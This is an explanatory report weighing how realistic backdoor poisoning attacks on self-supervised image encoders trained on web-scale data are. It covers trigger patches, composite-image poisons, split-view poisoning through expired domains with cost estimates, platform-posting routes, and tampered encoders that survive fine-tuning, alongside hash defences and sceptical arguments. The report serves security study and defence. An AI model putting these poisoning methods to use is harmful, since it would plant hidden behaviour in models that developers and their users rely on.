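# How realistic are attacks that poison web-scale collections of unlabeled images?

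## How image encoders learn without labels and how poisoned images change them

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker places altered examples where a developer will collect them as training data, and the trained model retains their effect. This report concerns attacks on image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Other programs use the embedding instead of the pixels to sort photographs, find similar pictures or estimate depth. Many programs can share one encoder, so a fault in it can reach all of them. Meta released a prominent encoder, DINOv2, in 2023. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) designed it to produce embeddings that work across tasks without any change to the encoder.

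Encoders of this kind learn from unlabeled images, mostly from the public web, and there are too many for people to inspect by eye. Anyone can post a picture that a crawler later collects. A poisoned image is one that an attacker places in the training collection to change what the encoder learns. Laboratory studies since 2021 have shown that a small share of such images can plant a hidden behaviour in the encoder. The collections in those studies held between about 50,000 and 1.3 million images. Large released encoders learn from a hundred to more than a thousand times as many images as the largest of those collections, and it is unclear how far the laboratory results apply to them.

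### Learning by matching crops

Self-supervised learning trains a network without labels, using only the images. Early methods trained it to solve puzzles, such as putting the shuffled tiles of a picture back in order. DINOv2 and most of its relatives instead compare different views of the same image. The training program takes two random crops, shifts their colours or blurs them a little, passes both through the network, and adjusts the network to make the two embeddings more alike.

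In a photograph of a Rottweiler on a lawn, one random crop may show the head and another the hind legs and some grass. Neither crop is labeled as part of a dog, but training pushes the network to give them similar embeddings. Doing this for thousands of dog photographs at once brings the embeddings of heads, legs and whole dogs close together. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (Scardecchia, 2025) surveys this line of work and describes random crops as a key to its success, since two crops of one picture may be neighbours, or one may be part of the other.

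An encoder can also satisfy the demand for agreement by giving every image the same embedding, a useless solution called collapse. Contrastive methods such as SimCLR and MoCo prevent it by pushing the embeddings of different images apart. DINO, the method on which DINOv2 builds, uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. Training adjusts only the student directly, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. Each copy turns a view into a probability distribution over a large set of learned prototypes. For one pair of views, the loss is −Σ p_t log p_s, where p_t is the teacher's distribution for one view and p_s is the student's for the other. For a given p_t, the loss is smallest when the two distributions match. DINO prevents collapse by re-centring and sharpening the teacher's output.

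In practice there are more than two crops. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), the successor to DINOv2, cuts two large "global" and eight small "local" crops from every image. In its public ImageNet recipe, which *Growing to See* (2026) follows, a global crop covers 32 to 100% of the image and a local crop 5 to 32%. The student processes all ten crops and the teacher only the two global ones, which makes 2 × 9 = 18 pairs per image. Both DINOv2 and DINOv3 add a second task, in which the student predicts the teacher's output for hidden patches. Crop sizes matter to a poison because they determine which parts of a picture appear together in one view.

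To classify images from their embeddings, researchers commonly train a linear probe. They freeze the encoder, run a few labeled images through it, and fit a simple classifier to the resulting embeddings. For an embedding z, the probe computes a score w·z + b for each class, with separate weights w and offset b per class, and picks the class with the highest score. Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, trained such probes on 1% or 10% of the labels in ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of the ImageNet benchmark. One percent is about 13 images per class. So few can be enough because the encoder has already grouped images of Rottweilers, for example, in one region of the embedding space, and the labels are only needed to identify that region as "Rottweiler". The probe will also classify as a Rottweiler any other image that training has moved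 into that region.

### A patch that reads as "Rottweiler"

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The trigger is often a small coloured patch. The target category is the class that the attacker wants a classifier to assign to any image that contains the trigger.

In one experiment, Saha and colleagues targeted the Rottweiler category by pasting a 50-by-50-pixel patch onto half of the Rottweiler photographs in ImageNet-100. They trained an encoder on the whole collection without labels, using MoCo v2, and then fitted a linear probe to clean labeled images. The probe classified about half of ordinary photographs correctly, the same as a probe on an unpoisoned encoder. When they pasted the patch onto the validation images, the probe misclassified 458 photographs of other things as Rottweilers, compared with 25 for the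 unpoisoned encoder. The attacker in this scenario does not alter the probe, its labels or the training program.

Backdoor attacks are usually measured by their success rate, the share of triggered test images from other classes that the classifier assigns to the target category. ImageNet-100 has 50 validation images per class, so there are 4,950 from the other 99 classes, and 458 of these is about 9%. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, also found that the earlier work's false-positive counts amount to rates below 10%. The jump from 25 to 458 clearly shows that the poisons changed the encoder, but an attacker who needs one particular photograph to pass as a Rottweiler would still fail about nine times in ten.

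### How a poison works without a label

In supervised training, an attacker can paste a trigger onto assorted pictures and label them all "Rottweiler", so the model learns to associate the trigger with that label. Without labels, the model has to learn the link between trigger and category from the pictures alone, and there are two accounts of how it does.

Saha and colleagues proposed that the attack works because the trigger and the target category appear together. The trigger is placed on photographs of the target category, here Rottweilers, and both crops of a photograph often contain it along with part of the dog. The patch has fixed colours and edges, so it changes much less from crop to crop than the dog does. Detecting it is therefore an easy way to make the two embeddings agree, and the network learns to detect it well. Since the patch appears only in pictures of Rottweilers, the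 network learns it as another feature of Rottweilers, like a black-and-tan coat. At test time, the patch alone is strong enough evidence to move the embedding of a picture of something else into the Rottweiler region.

The group tested a rival explanation, that the attack works because one crop happens to catch the trigger while the other misses it. In a control experiment with MoCo v2, they put the trigger in only one view and took the other view from the clean version of the same photograph. Averaged over ten pairs of target category and trigger, the number of false positives fell from 461 to 52, compared with 23 for the unpoisoned encoder. Adding more poisoned images from random categories, with the trigger in both views to encourage the network to learn the patch, did not strengthen the attack, and the average was 47. The trigger therefore had to be visible in both views for the attack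 to work well, though a trigger in one view may still have some effect, since 52 is about twice the baseline.

Two more of their results fit this explanation. When they scattered the trigger over 5% of all images regardless of category, ten times the usual amount of poison, accuracy on triggered images dropped by only about five points, as one would expect if the encoder had no single category to associate with the patch. The attack also had little effect on encoders that learned from tile puzzles or from guessing rotations, tasks that don't require two views to agree. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because those encoders were poor at recognising anything (the probes on them reached about 20% accuracy).

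Zhang and colleagues start from the explanation that the control seemed to rule out. In their cross-crop account, one crop contains the target object without the trigger, the other contains the trigger without the object, and training pulls the two embeddings together. After enough such pairs, the encoder gives the trigger alone an embedding close to the object's. The strength of a poison then depends on the probability that a random pair of crops splits in this way. For a given crop size, they calculate this by multiplying the probability that a crop falls on the object alone by the probability that a crop includes the trigger alone, and they then average the result over crop sizes. Their attack, CorruptEncoder, uses composite images that place a cut-out of the target object and a trigger side by side on an unrelated background.

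There is good evidence that composites work through this route. With ordinary random cropping, the attack success rate was 89.9%. Without random cropping it was 2%, but the probe's accuracy on clean images also fell from 60.8% to 32.4%, so the encoder may have been too poor to learn the link. The group got stronger evidence from a smaller change, forcing the second crop to lie close to the first so that a pair would tend to show the object twice or the trigger twice. The success rate fell to 0.9%, while accuracy stayed at about 56%. When the group kept random cropping but removed all the other alterations, such as blurring, the success rate was still 69.3%.

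A trigger in one view had almost no effect in one group's experiments and a decisive effect in another's, probably because of what else the two views shared. In the control by Saha and colleagues, both views came from the same photograph of a dog, so the network could match them using the dog and ignore the patch. In a composite image, a crop of the object and a crop of the trigger have almost nothing in common, so the network can match them only by linking object and trigger. This explanation is an inference from the two designs, and neither group measured it directly. If it is right, the two accounts are compatible because they describe different kinds of poison, and the later composite-image attacks succeed much more often because they train the network to match crops of the object with crops of the trigger.

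Neither account applies easily to masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of a single picture rather than comparing two views. Saha and colleagues found their attack much weaker against these models, with false positives rising from 13 to 82. But they had retrained the whole network on labeled images in that test, which may have weakened the backdoor.

### Three ways to state the amount of poison

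Studies measure the amount of poison in different ways, and much of the disagreement about web-scale risk is about which measure to hold constant when extrapolating to larger collections. The poison count is the number of poisoned images. The poison fraction is that count divided by the total number of images in the collection. The category share is the count divided by the number of images of the target category in the collection.

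The Rottweiler experiment used 650 poisoned images. ImageNet-100 has about 1,300 images in each of 100 categories, or about 130,000 in all, so the attack poisoned 0.5% of the dataset and half of the Rottweiler images. Within one collection, the number of poisoned images, their fraction of the dataset and their share of the category rise and fall together, but this need not hold between collections. When Saha and colleagues moved to the full ImageNet-1k, which has a thousand categories, they poisoned every image of the target category, about 1,300. The number of poisoned images doubled and their share of the category rose from half to all, but their fraction of the dataset fell to 0.1%.

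The category share can also be meaningless. Zhang and colleagues used 650 poisons as well, but in their default test the target category came from a hundred classes outside the encoder's training collection, so the poisons were practically the only pictures of that category the encoder processed.

### How large the collections are

CIFAR-10, the smallest of the datasets usually used for testing, has 50,000 tiny training images in ten classes. ImageNet-1k has 1,281,167, according to *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026). Oquab and colleagues selected 142 million images for DINOv2 from a deduplicated web pool of about 1.2 billion. The main part of DINOv3's training data is 1.689 billion images from roughly 17 billion in public Instagram posts. Siméoni and colleagues also added some public datasets to it, and images similar to those in chosen benchmark sets.

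Other encoders have been trained on similar numbers of images with less selection. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used the DINOv2 method on 2 billion web images from MetaCLIP, a collection of captioned pictures, without the captions. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Pixio, a masked autoencoder, on 2 billion lightly filtered web images. Newer training sets are not always larger. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents LingBot-Vision as a rival to DINOv3, and trained it on about 161 million images selected from 2 billion raw ones. The even newer corpus in *Learning from Next-Frame Prediction* (2026) combines about 145 million images with 24 million videos.

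The last column of the table shows the calculated number of images an attacker would have to place in the final collection to reach the 0.5% used in the Rottweiler experiment.

| Collection | Images used for training | Where they come from | 0.5% of the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | labeled benchmark, 10 classes | 250 |
| ImageNet-100 | about 130,000 | 100 classes of ImageNet | 650 |
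| ImageNet-1k | 1,281,167 | labeled benchmark, 1,000 classes | about 6,400 |
| DINOv2 (Oquab and colleagues) | 142 million | web pool of about 1.2 billion | 710,000 |
| LingBot-Vision (Fu and colleagues) | about 161 million | 2 billion raw images | about 805,000 |
| DINOv3, main part (Siméoni and colleagues) | 1,689 million | about 17 billion Instagram images | about 8.4 million |
| Web-SSL (Fan and colleagues) | 2 billion | MetaCLIP web images | 10 million |
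| Pixio (Yang and colleagues) | 2 billion | web crawl, lightly filtered | 10 million |

Read the other way, 650 poisons in DINOv2's collection would be a fraction of about 0.0005%.

Collection size also affects how often training uses each image. The public ImageNet recipe for DINOv3 goes through the collection about 200 times. Yang and colleagues drew 20 billion samples from their 2 billion images, or roughly ten per image, and Fan and colleagues used each image once in their main runs. A poisoned image that gets 200 chances to produce a useful pair of crops in a small run may get only one in a large run. Comparing only the number or fraction of poisoned images misses this difference.

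## The case that laboratory attacks carry over to web collections

No one appears to have published an attack on an image-only encoder trained on a billion images, so the case for taking the threat seriously relies on indirect evidence. Developers do not look at the images they train on, and anyone can publish an image. In tests, small amounts of poisoned data have planted backdoors. A poisoned encoder also passes its backdoor to classifiers built on it, with no further effort by the attacker.

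### Images that nobody inspects

Saha and colleagues made this argument about SEER, an earlier Meta encoder trained on a billion public Instagram images. They were certain that "nobody has inspected" those images for poisons. Developers use self-supervised learning to avoid the cost of labeling, but checking an image by hand costs about as much as labeling it, so a developer who could afford to inspect the whole collection could probably have labeled it.

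Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, argued the same about CLIP and similar models, which learn from images with captions. No person reviews the web data before training, so they argued that "the likelihood of at least one adversary is high". Developers do clean the data automatically, but Carlini and Terzis point out that the cleaning programs are designed to remove obvious noise, not to stop an attacker.

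Recent papers repeat the argument. *BadCLIP++* (2026) treats data poisoning as more realistic than an attack in which the attacker controls the training, because large captioned collections are hard to clean thoroughly. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) states that training on internet-scale data "enlarges the attack surface". These claims are premises in the introductions of attack and defence papers, and no new measurements support them. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, apply the argument to DINOv2, whose data they describe as uncurated and often without manual review. "Uncurated" is inaccurate, given how Oquab and colleagues selected the images.

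The history of LAION-5B supports the premise better. LAION, a non-profit that builds open datasets, released it in 2022 as a list of about 5.8 billion image addresses with captions. LAION had filtered the list for illegal material, but in December 2023 a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory found about a thousand links to suspected child abuse images. LAION (2024) then compared the list with 16 million digital fingerprints of known abuse images and addresses, and found 2,236 matches, or about one image in 2.6 million. It concluded that filters alone were not reliable enough. These images had passed a filter aimed at that kind of content, and LAION could find them later only because child protection groups keep lists of known images, whereas nobody has such a list for an attacker's new poisons.

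### The founding experiment

The Rottweiler attack was one of ten runs that followed the same steps, with about 650 poisons each. Each run had its own target category from ImageNet-100 and its own trigger patch. To make each patch, Saha and colleagues enlarged a random grid of 4 by 4 coloured pixels into a smooth square, which they pasted at random positions. The encoder was a ResNet-18, a small image network, and they trained the probe on 1% of the labels.

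The group ran the attack on several training methods. Like MoCo v2, BYOL pulls two views of an image together, but it does not push different images apart. MSF also pulls each view towards its nearest neighbours among other images. The table shows the false positives (images of other things that the probe assigned to the target category) and the attack success rates, again out of 4,950 images.

| Training method | Average false positives, unpoisoned encoder | Average false positives, poisoned encoder | Average attack success rate | Lowest and highest of the ten pairs |
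|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 23 | 461 | 9.3% | 1.9% to 29.9% |
| BYOL | 15 | 1,442 | 29.1% | 5.8% to 74.4% |
| MSF | 13 | 830 | 16.8% | 0.3% to 50.9% |
| Masked autoencoder | 13 | 82 | 1.7% | 0.3% to 5.9% |

The masked autoencoder is not strictly comparable, because it used a larger network and the group retrained all of it on the labeled images.

Results vary widely around these averages. With BYOL, a trigger aimed at "gas mask" produced 3,682 false positives, while one aimed at "vacuum cleaner" produced 289. With MSF, the Rottweiler attack failed by this measure, because the probe produced 14 false positives, one fewer than with the unpoisoned encoder. An attacker who poisons a collection once and cannot test the result in advance would not know which outcome to expect.

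When the group trained a better classifier, using 10% of the labels instead of 1%, the backdoor's average false positives rose to 606 for MoCo v2, 1,872 for BYOL and 1,491 for MSF, or 12%, 38% and 30% of the possible images. This matters outside the laboratory because a company that builds a product on an encoder may well have more than the 13 labeled images per class used in the 1% setting.

Saha and colleagues used a small network and a small collection because they wanted to do many training runs, which take a lot of computation. On the full ImageNet-1k, they tested only one target category, Rottweiler, with MoCo v2. False positives rose from 52 to 1,013. The validation set has 49,950 images of other categories, so the success rate was about 2%, compared with 9% for the same target and trigger on ImageNet-100.

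The lower figure is partly due to how narrow ImageNet-1k's classes are. The most common wrong answers for triggered images were all dog breeds, including Doberman and Staffordshire bullterrier, so the trigger often moved an image to the right region of the embedding space but not into the exact class. The group also tried to target cats in general by poisoning a tenth of the images in each of ten cat categories, from tabby to snow leopard. Triggered images then produced 1,538 false positives for "Egyptian cat", 608 for "tabby cat" and 561 for "tiger cat". Getting a picture classified as some kind of cat is therefore easier than the 2% figure suggests.

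Later attacks are much stronger. Chen and colleagues also placed about 650 poisoned images in ImageNet-100 and reached success rates between 65% and 97% across four training methods, though their attacker has to collect pictures of the target category. The low rates of 2021 were therefore due to a weakness in an early attack rather than to the amount of poison.

### The evidence from larger collections

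All of the image-only results above come from collections of at most 1.3 million images, and the attack by Saha and colleagues weakened as they lowered the poison fraction. For evidence at larger scale, supporters of the case cite work on models trained on captioned images, in which Carlini and Terzis planted backdoors with a poison fraction of only 0.01%. The small fraction matters because, by their calculation, an attacker using the rates that earlier attacks on labeled data required would have to alter a million images in CLIP's training set, which they called "not realistic". The 0.5% used in the founding experiment is not realistic by their standard either, since it would be about two million images in a collection of that size.

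Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) ran the closest thing to a full-scale test in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They trained an open version of CLIP on LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images, after replacing some images in their own copy. For each of ten target labels, they chose one unrelated picture and used 1,000 poisoned images, or 0.00025% of the collection, to make the model give the picture that label. This worked for 60% of the targets. In a second test, again with 1,000 poisoned images per picture, they tried to make a safety filter treat harmless pictures as unsafe, and succeeded with 90% of them.

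These results show that poisoning a very small fraction of a dataset can still affect a model trained on hundreds of millions of images. They are weaker evidence about image-only encoders like DINOv2. Each attack changed how the model treated one fixed picture, whereas a backdoor has to work on any picture that contains the trigger. The attacks also relied heavily on captions, which image-only encoders do not receive. The group replaced images whose captions already contained the target label. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) compares text supervision to label manipulation and describes it as easier to attack than training on images alone.

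### One encoder behind many classifiers

Like Saha and colleagues, Carlini and Terzis assume an attacker who loses all control once training ends. The backdoor can still reach programs that use the encoder, which is why *The Platonic Defense* (2026) considers such backdoors a severe threat. People who download an encoder also have difficulty checking it because, according to *BackdoorIDS*, earlier defences rely heavily on the original training data, which these users usually cannot get.

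One encoder can also hold several backdoors. Chen and colleagues gave each of four target categories its own trigger, and the success rate stayed at 94.3% for one set of four and 92.7% for another. They poisoned half of each targeted category, or about 2% of ImageNet-100 in total.

A given backdoor can harm only some of the programs that use a poisoned encoder. A trigger that makes the encoder treat pictures as more like Rottweilers does little to a classifier that has no dog category, so an attacker who poisons a general-purpose encoder has to guess which categories its users will care about. The effect on other kinds of program, such as one that estimates depth, is unclear. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) notes that most studies measure the damage only through later classification or object detection.

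### Old addresses with new owners

Most poisoning research assumes that the poisoned images are already in the collection. In the talk *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, Carlini (2023) observed that there had been almost no "real" attacks despite about 6,000 papers on attacks against machine learning, and suggested that researchers had studied the possible impact of an attack without asking whether one was possible. Carlini and colleagues therefore set out to find how an attacker could get images into a collection and how much it would cost.

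They found a weakness in how large collections are distributed. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) describes how LAION's researchers built LAION-5B by extracting image links and their descriptions from web pages archived by Common Crawl, a non-profit. LAION publishes the links, not copies of the images. When someone found their medical records in the collection and asked for their removal, one of its creators replied that the curators "are not hosting any of these images", according to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025). Anyone training on the collection has to download the images from the listed addresses, sometimes years after LAION recorded those addresses.

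After a curator compiles a collection of image addresses, some website owners stop paying for their domain names. Anyone can then register an expired domain and choose which images the old addresses return. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because later downloaders receive different images from those the curator collected. In 2022, expired domains hosted 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M. The group estimated that, at 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the collection, or about 40,000 images.

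Even on the day COYO-700M appeared, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of it for less than $1,000, because its creators had taken nearly a year to collect it and some domains had expired in that time. To find out whether people still downloaded the older lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each of ten collections and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of an image. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for existing attacks in the smaller Conceptual Captions collection and in a few thousand of the domains in LAION-400M, and found no malicious changes.

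How alarming the $60 attack is depends on whether the number of poisoned images matters or their share of the collection. The 40,000 images it could poison are more than 60 times as many as Saha and colleagues used, but they make up only 0.01% of LAION-400M, a fiftieth of the fraction in the founding experiment. To poison 0.5% of LAION-400M, an attacker would need about 70% of all the images on its expired domains. In the English part of LAION-5B, only 0.29% of the images were on expired domains, so an attacker who bought every expired domain still could not reach 0.5%.

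### Integrity checks and their adoption

Carlini and colleagues proposed a simple defence in which the curator publishes a cryptographic hash of each image file and the downloader discards every image whose hash does not match. A hash is a short code that changes if the file changes at all. After the group contacted them, curators published hashes for six collections, including LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The group also added optional hash checking to img2dataset, the most widely used download tool.

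Checking hashes discards a lot of data, because websites often resize or re-encode their pictures for harmless reasons. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. A developer who insisted on matching hashes would lose about two thirds of the collection. According to Carlini and colleagues, LAION made the hashes optional for LAION-400M because many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

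The reviewers at the 2024 security conference that accepted the paper objected that the attack works only on datasets that lack standard integrity protection. Carlini and colleagues agreed, but replied that every large dataset of the past decade had lacked it. Three more large datasets had appeared without hashes since they first posted the paper.

By 2026, hashes had been partly adopted as a defense. In August 2024 LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of its list. heise online's *RE-LAION-5B* explains that the new list holds a hash and an address for each image. LAION had computed those hashes in early 2023 because of the poisoning study, and later used them to find the illegal images. People still use the list. LAION's download page for part of it shows 4,269 downloads in one month and lists 33 models trained on that data, including some image encoders. There appears to be no public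 audit of how many downloaders check the hashes. Checking them also cannot detect a poisoned image that was already at its address when LAION computed the hashes.

### Fresh crawls and single platforms

The $60 estimate does not apply directly to most of the encoders in this argument. It assumes, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge, that the attacker can read the list of addresses before the victim downloads the images. The teams behind DINOv2 and Pixio gathered their images from web crawls, and the DINOv3 team drew on Instagram posts, so an attacker would have had no such list. The estimate is more relevant to an image-only encoder whose developer downloads a public list of captioned images and ignores the captions. The attacker could then use any expired domain on the list, whatever the captions.

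To poison a fresh crawl, an attacker has to publish the poisons beforehand on pages the crawler will visit, usually without knowing when it will come. A predictable schedule makes this much easier. Wikipedia, for example, publishes copies of its articles on a known schedule and processes the articles in order. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker who timed edits to land just before the copying could have altered 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot, even though editors would soon have reversed the changes. That estimate is for text, and a company that crawls the web for its own images has no reason to announce its schedule. No one seems to have estimated the cost of placing a given number of images in such a crawl.

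Fresh crawls are harder to target than published lists, but they are also harder to protect. Hashes do not protect them, because a hash check compares a download with an earlier, trusted copy, and a new crawl has none. Carlini and colleagues concede this for Common Crawl, which also has no curator to spot malicious edits and no normal limit on how much a page may change between visits. They suggest that developers could accept an image and caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, but leave the details to future work.

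People have already published images to affect training. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) recounts that after the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion, artists on the portfolio site ArtStation uploaded pictures reading "NoAI" to taint the data of future models. The protest shows that some people have both a motive to interfere and an easy way to publish images, though it does not show that they could build a working backdoor.

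To poison a collection that comes from one platform, an attacker only needs accounts on that platform. Saha and colleagues describe this route and add that groups could coordinate to post more poisons on sites such as Instagram. The main part of DINOv3's training data contains about one in ten of the Instagram images in its original pool. If the selection kept poisons at the same rate as other images, an attacker would have needed roughly 6,500 public posts to place 650 poisons in the final collection, and roughly 85 million to poison 0.5% of it. A few people could make 6,500 posts over some months, but 85 million would take a very large network of accounts, which the platform would have a good chance of noticing because it can see who posts what.

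## The case that laboratory attacks overstate the risk

Sceptics raise several technical objections: a huge collection may dilute the poisons, curation may remove them before training starts, and other researchers may fail to reproduce the published attacks. They also question the attacker's incentives. Many people could publish a few thousand poisoned pictures, but that does not mean anyone would choose to. Someone who poisons a web crawl does not know who will use the encoder trained on it or for what, may wait years to learn whether the attack worked, and can often reach the same goal more easily in other ways.

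No one appears to have argued in full that laboratory attacks overstate the risk to image-only encoders. Those who openly make this argument write about attacks on machine learning in general. Much of the other support comes from concessions by people who study or build poisoning attacks and still regard them as a threat. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning research, recommends that researchers test their attacks on real applications and assume that attackers have less knowledge of the target and less control over its data.

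### Why attackers prefer simpler methods

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched a public database of AI incidents for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a finished model, and found none. They then examined about 9,000 web pages that had left a security company's phishing detector uncertain in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. Among the others were tricks that had been known for decades. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) lists some of these tricks, including cropping, masking and logo stretching, and also concludes that real attackers often use simple methods.

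The group argues that attackers pick the cheapest method that works. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars. All this evidence is about fooling finished models, and the group concedes that it cannot yet prove its claim. Applying the claim to poisoning is an inference, but a reasonable one, because a poisoner has to wait for someone to train and release a model before learning whether the attack worked, while the owner of a phishing page soon learns whether it got past the filter and can try another.

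In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris apply this reasoning to poisoning. They define a company's risk as the probability of an attack times its cost. In their simplest model, an attack costs as much as an ordinary error, and a perfect defence is worth having only if it lowers accuracy by less than A × p, where A is the undefended model's accuracy and p is the share of predictions that are attacks. With 95% accuracy and 1% attacks, the defence must lower accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points. For poisoning they set p near zero, so almost no loss of accuracy would be justified. They call poisoning "unrealistic" for attackers with limited knowledge of the target, and argue that someone who has to alter a lot of data probably has better uses for the effort.

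They judged the probability to be near zero but did not measure it. Their conclusion depends on that estimate, because they also rate the damage from a successful attack as large. They limit the conclusion to the average company, and a developer whose encoder thousands of other programs rely on is in a different position.

Survey evidence suggests that attackers have less access to training data than many backdoor papers assume. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry, and only 6.6% said their training data was publicly accessible. In an earlier review, 20 of the 32 backdoor papers assumed an attacker who alters 10 to 30% of the data, which Grosse and colleagues consider impractical.

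This criticism only partly applies to attacks on image encoders. The 0.5% used in the Rottweiler experiment is far below that range, although 0.5% of a web-scale collection would still be a great many images. The access figure also understates the exposure of web-trained encoders. A tenth of the respondents who kept their final training data closed had taken more than three quarters of it from public sources, as developers of general-purpose encoders do. Grosse and colleagues themselves conclude that the assumptions behind poisoning and backdoor attacks hold in some companies.

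### Attacking an unknown user

A researcher who attacks ImageNet-100 knows its hundred categories, picks one, trains the encoder and measures the success rate. An outsider has none of these advantages. Suppose a seller of banned goods wants photographs of them to pass an online marketplace's image filter. Enough poisons have to reach the collection, and the encoder has to learn the backdoor. The marketplace then has to adopt that encoder and build a filter with a suitable category, and any further training has to leave the backdoor intact. If each of these five conditions independently had a 50% chance of being met, the plan would succeed about 3% of the time. These probabilities are invented, but they show how several moderate uncertainties can together make success unlikely.

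*Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (2025) makes a similar criticism of research on language models, where each further stage of training adds to the attacker's uncertainty. Average success rates also hide differences between targets. Saha and colleagues' results varied widely from one target to another, and a seller targeting one category cannot switch to an easier one. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) criticizes such averages in the related setting of attacks on individual test images, and argues that researchers should report results for the hardest targets.

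Fine-tuning, or further training, is common. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 48.1% of respondents said they fine-tune models made by others. Fine-tuning can destroy a backdoor. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) reports that the success rate of one earlier attack fell from 99% to 0% when the user retrained every layer. This objection is weaker for DINOv2 and similar encoders, which their developers designed to work without further training.

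The delay is also a serious problem for the attacker. Collection alone can take months, and someone then has to train an encoder, release it and find users. The attacker can download a published encoder and test the trigger, but may never learn whether the attack worked if the developer keeps the encoder private. In either case, an attacker who fails has to start again with a later collection.

If expired domains cost only $60 a year, even a 3% chance of success is attractive when the reward is large enough. An attacker who would target any of a hundred marketplaces also has better odds than one who needs a particular marketplace. Uncertainty about success therefore deters people with a specific goal and a deadline much more than it deters a state agency or a group willing to plant several backdoors and wait.

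### Publishing a tampered encoder

An attacker can also alter an encoder directly instead of poisoning web data. BadEncoder, an early example, starts with a clean encoder and a few pictures of the target category. The attacker trains the encoder a little further so that any image with the trigger gets an embedding close to those of the target pictures, while ordinary images keep roughly the embeddings they had. The attacker then offers the altered encoder as a free model. According to *DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026), an attacker who tampers with an encoder controls the data, the network and the training, whereas one who poisons data knows only that the developer uses self-supervised learning. Tampering also lets the attacker test the backdoor before releasing the encoder.

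Fine-tuning used to be the weak point of this route as well, but Jin and colleagues designed their attack to survive it. They first look for a trigger that has no effect on the original encoder but works on copies they have fine-tuned. Next they train the encoder on the backdoor together with the ordinary task they expect the victim to have. Finally they train it to suppress the backdoor, so that the published encoder appears normal. When the victim fine-tunes the encoder on clean images, the suppression wears off and the backdoor returns.

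In one test by Jin and colleagues, the attacker prepared the encoder with one collection of satellite images, and the victim fine-tuned it on a different one. The trigger made a ResNet-50 classify 87% of images of other things as parking lots, compared with 18% for the best earlier attack. They also tested DINOv2 and CLIP encoders, and the highest success rate in any of their experiments was 97%. Six of the seven defences they tried could not reliably remove the backdoor without damaging the encoder, and the seventh works only on CLIP. The attacker still has to guess the kind of task and the target category, and Jin and colleagues do not claim that the attack carries over to unrelated tasks.

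Security teams already treat published models as a possible route for attackers. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that tampered model files, as well as poisoned datasets, can make coding agents run an attacker's commands.

Tampering with an encoder is clearly the better method against people who download encoders from strangers, but it does not work against someone who downloads DINOv2 from Meta. To plant a backdoor in that copy, an outsider would have to break into Meta, recruit an employee or poison the training data. Poisoning can therefore still be useful to an attacker who wants to reach users of a trusted encoder, even though tampering is easier. Because DINOv2 is public, such an attacker could also download it and search for small changes to a picture that fool the unmodified encoder. A backdoor has the advantage that one fixed trigger can work on many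 pictures.

### The record of real attacks

Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. In a 2025 conference paper, Raff and colleagues looked for real poisoning by attackers with little or partial knowledge of the target and found no examples. They started from a list of case studies kept by MITRE, an American non-profit, but excluded cases that relied on human effort alone.

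That rule excluded Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter until users taught it to post racist messages. Tay shows that the public will poison a system when doing so is easy, but it also fits the sceptics' account, because Tay learned as people talked to it and they saw the effect almost at once. Grosse and colleagues also mention their earlier study, which recorded some cases of poisoning in practice.

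The lack of known attacks on image collections would be stronger evidence if more people had looked for them. Carlini and colleagues searched for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. Among the larger domains in Conceptual Captions, they found one, owned by a domain squatter who had replaced every image with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains had at least one altered image by August 2022, mostly, it seems, for harmless reasons. The group examined a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most altered images. A large attack would probably have been among those 700, but one using a single small domain had only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being in the sample. Like a hash check, the method also could not detect a poisoned image that was already online when LAION recorded its address.

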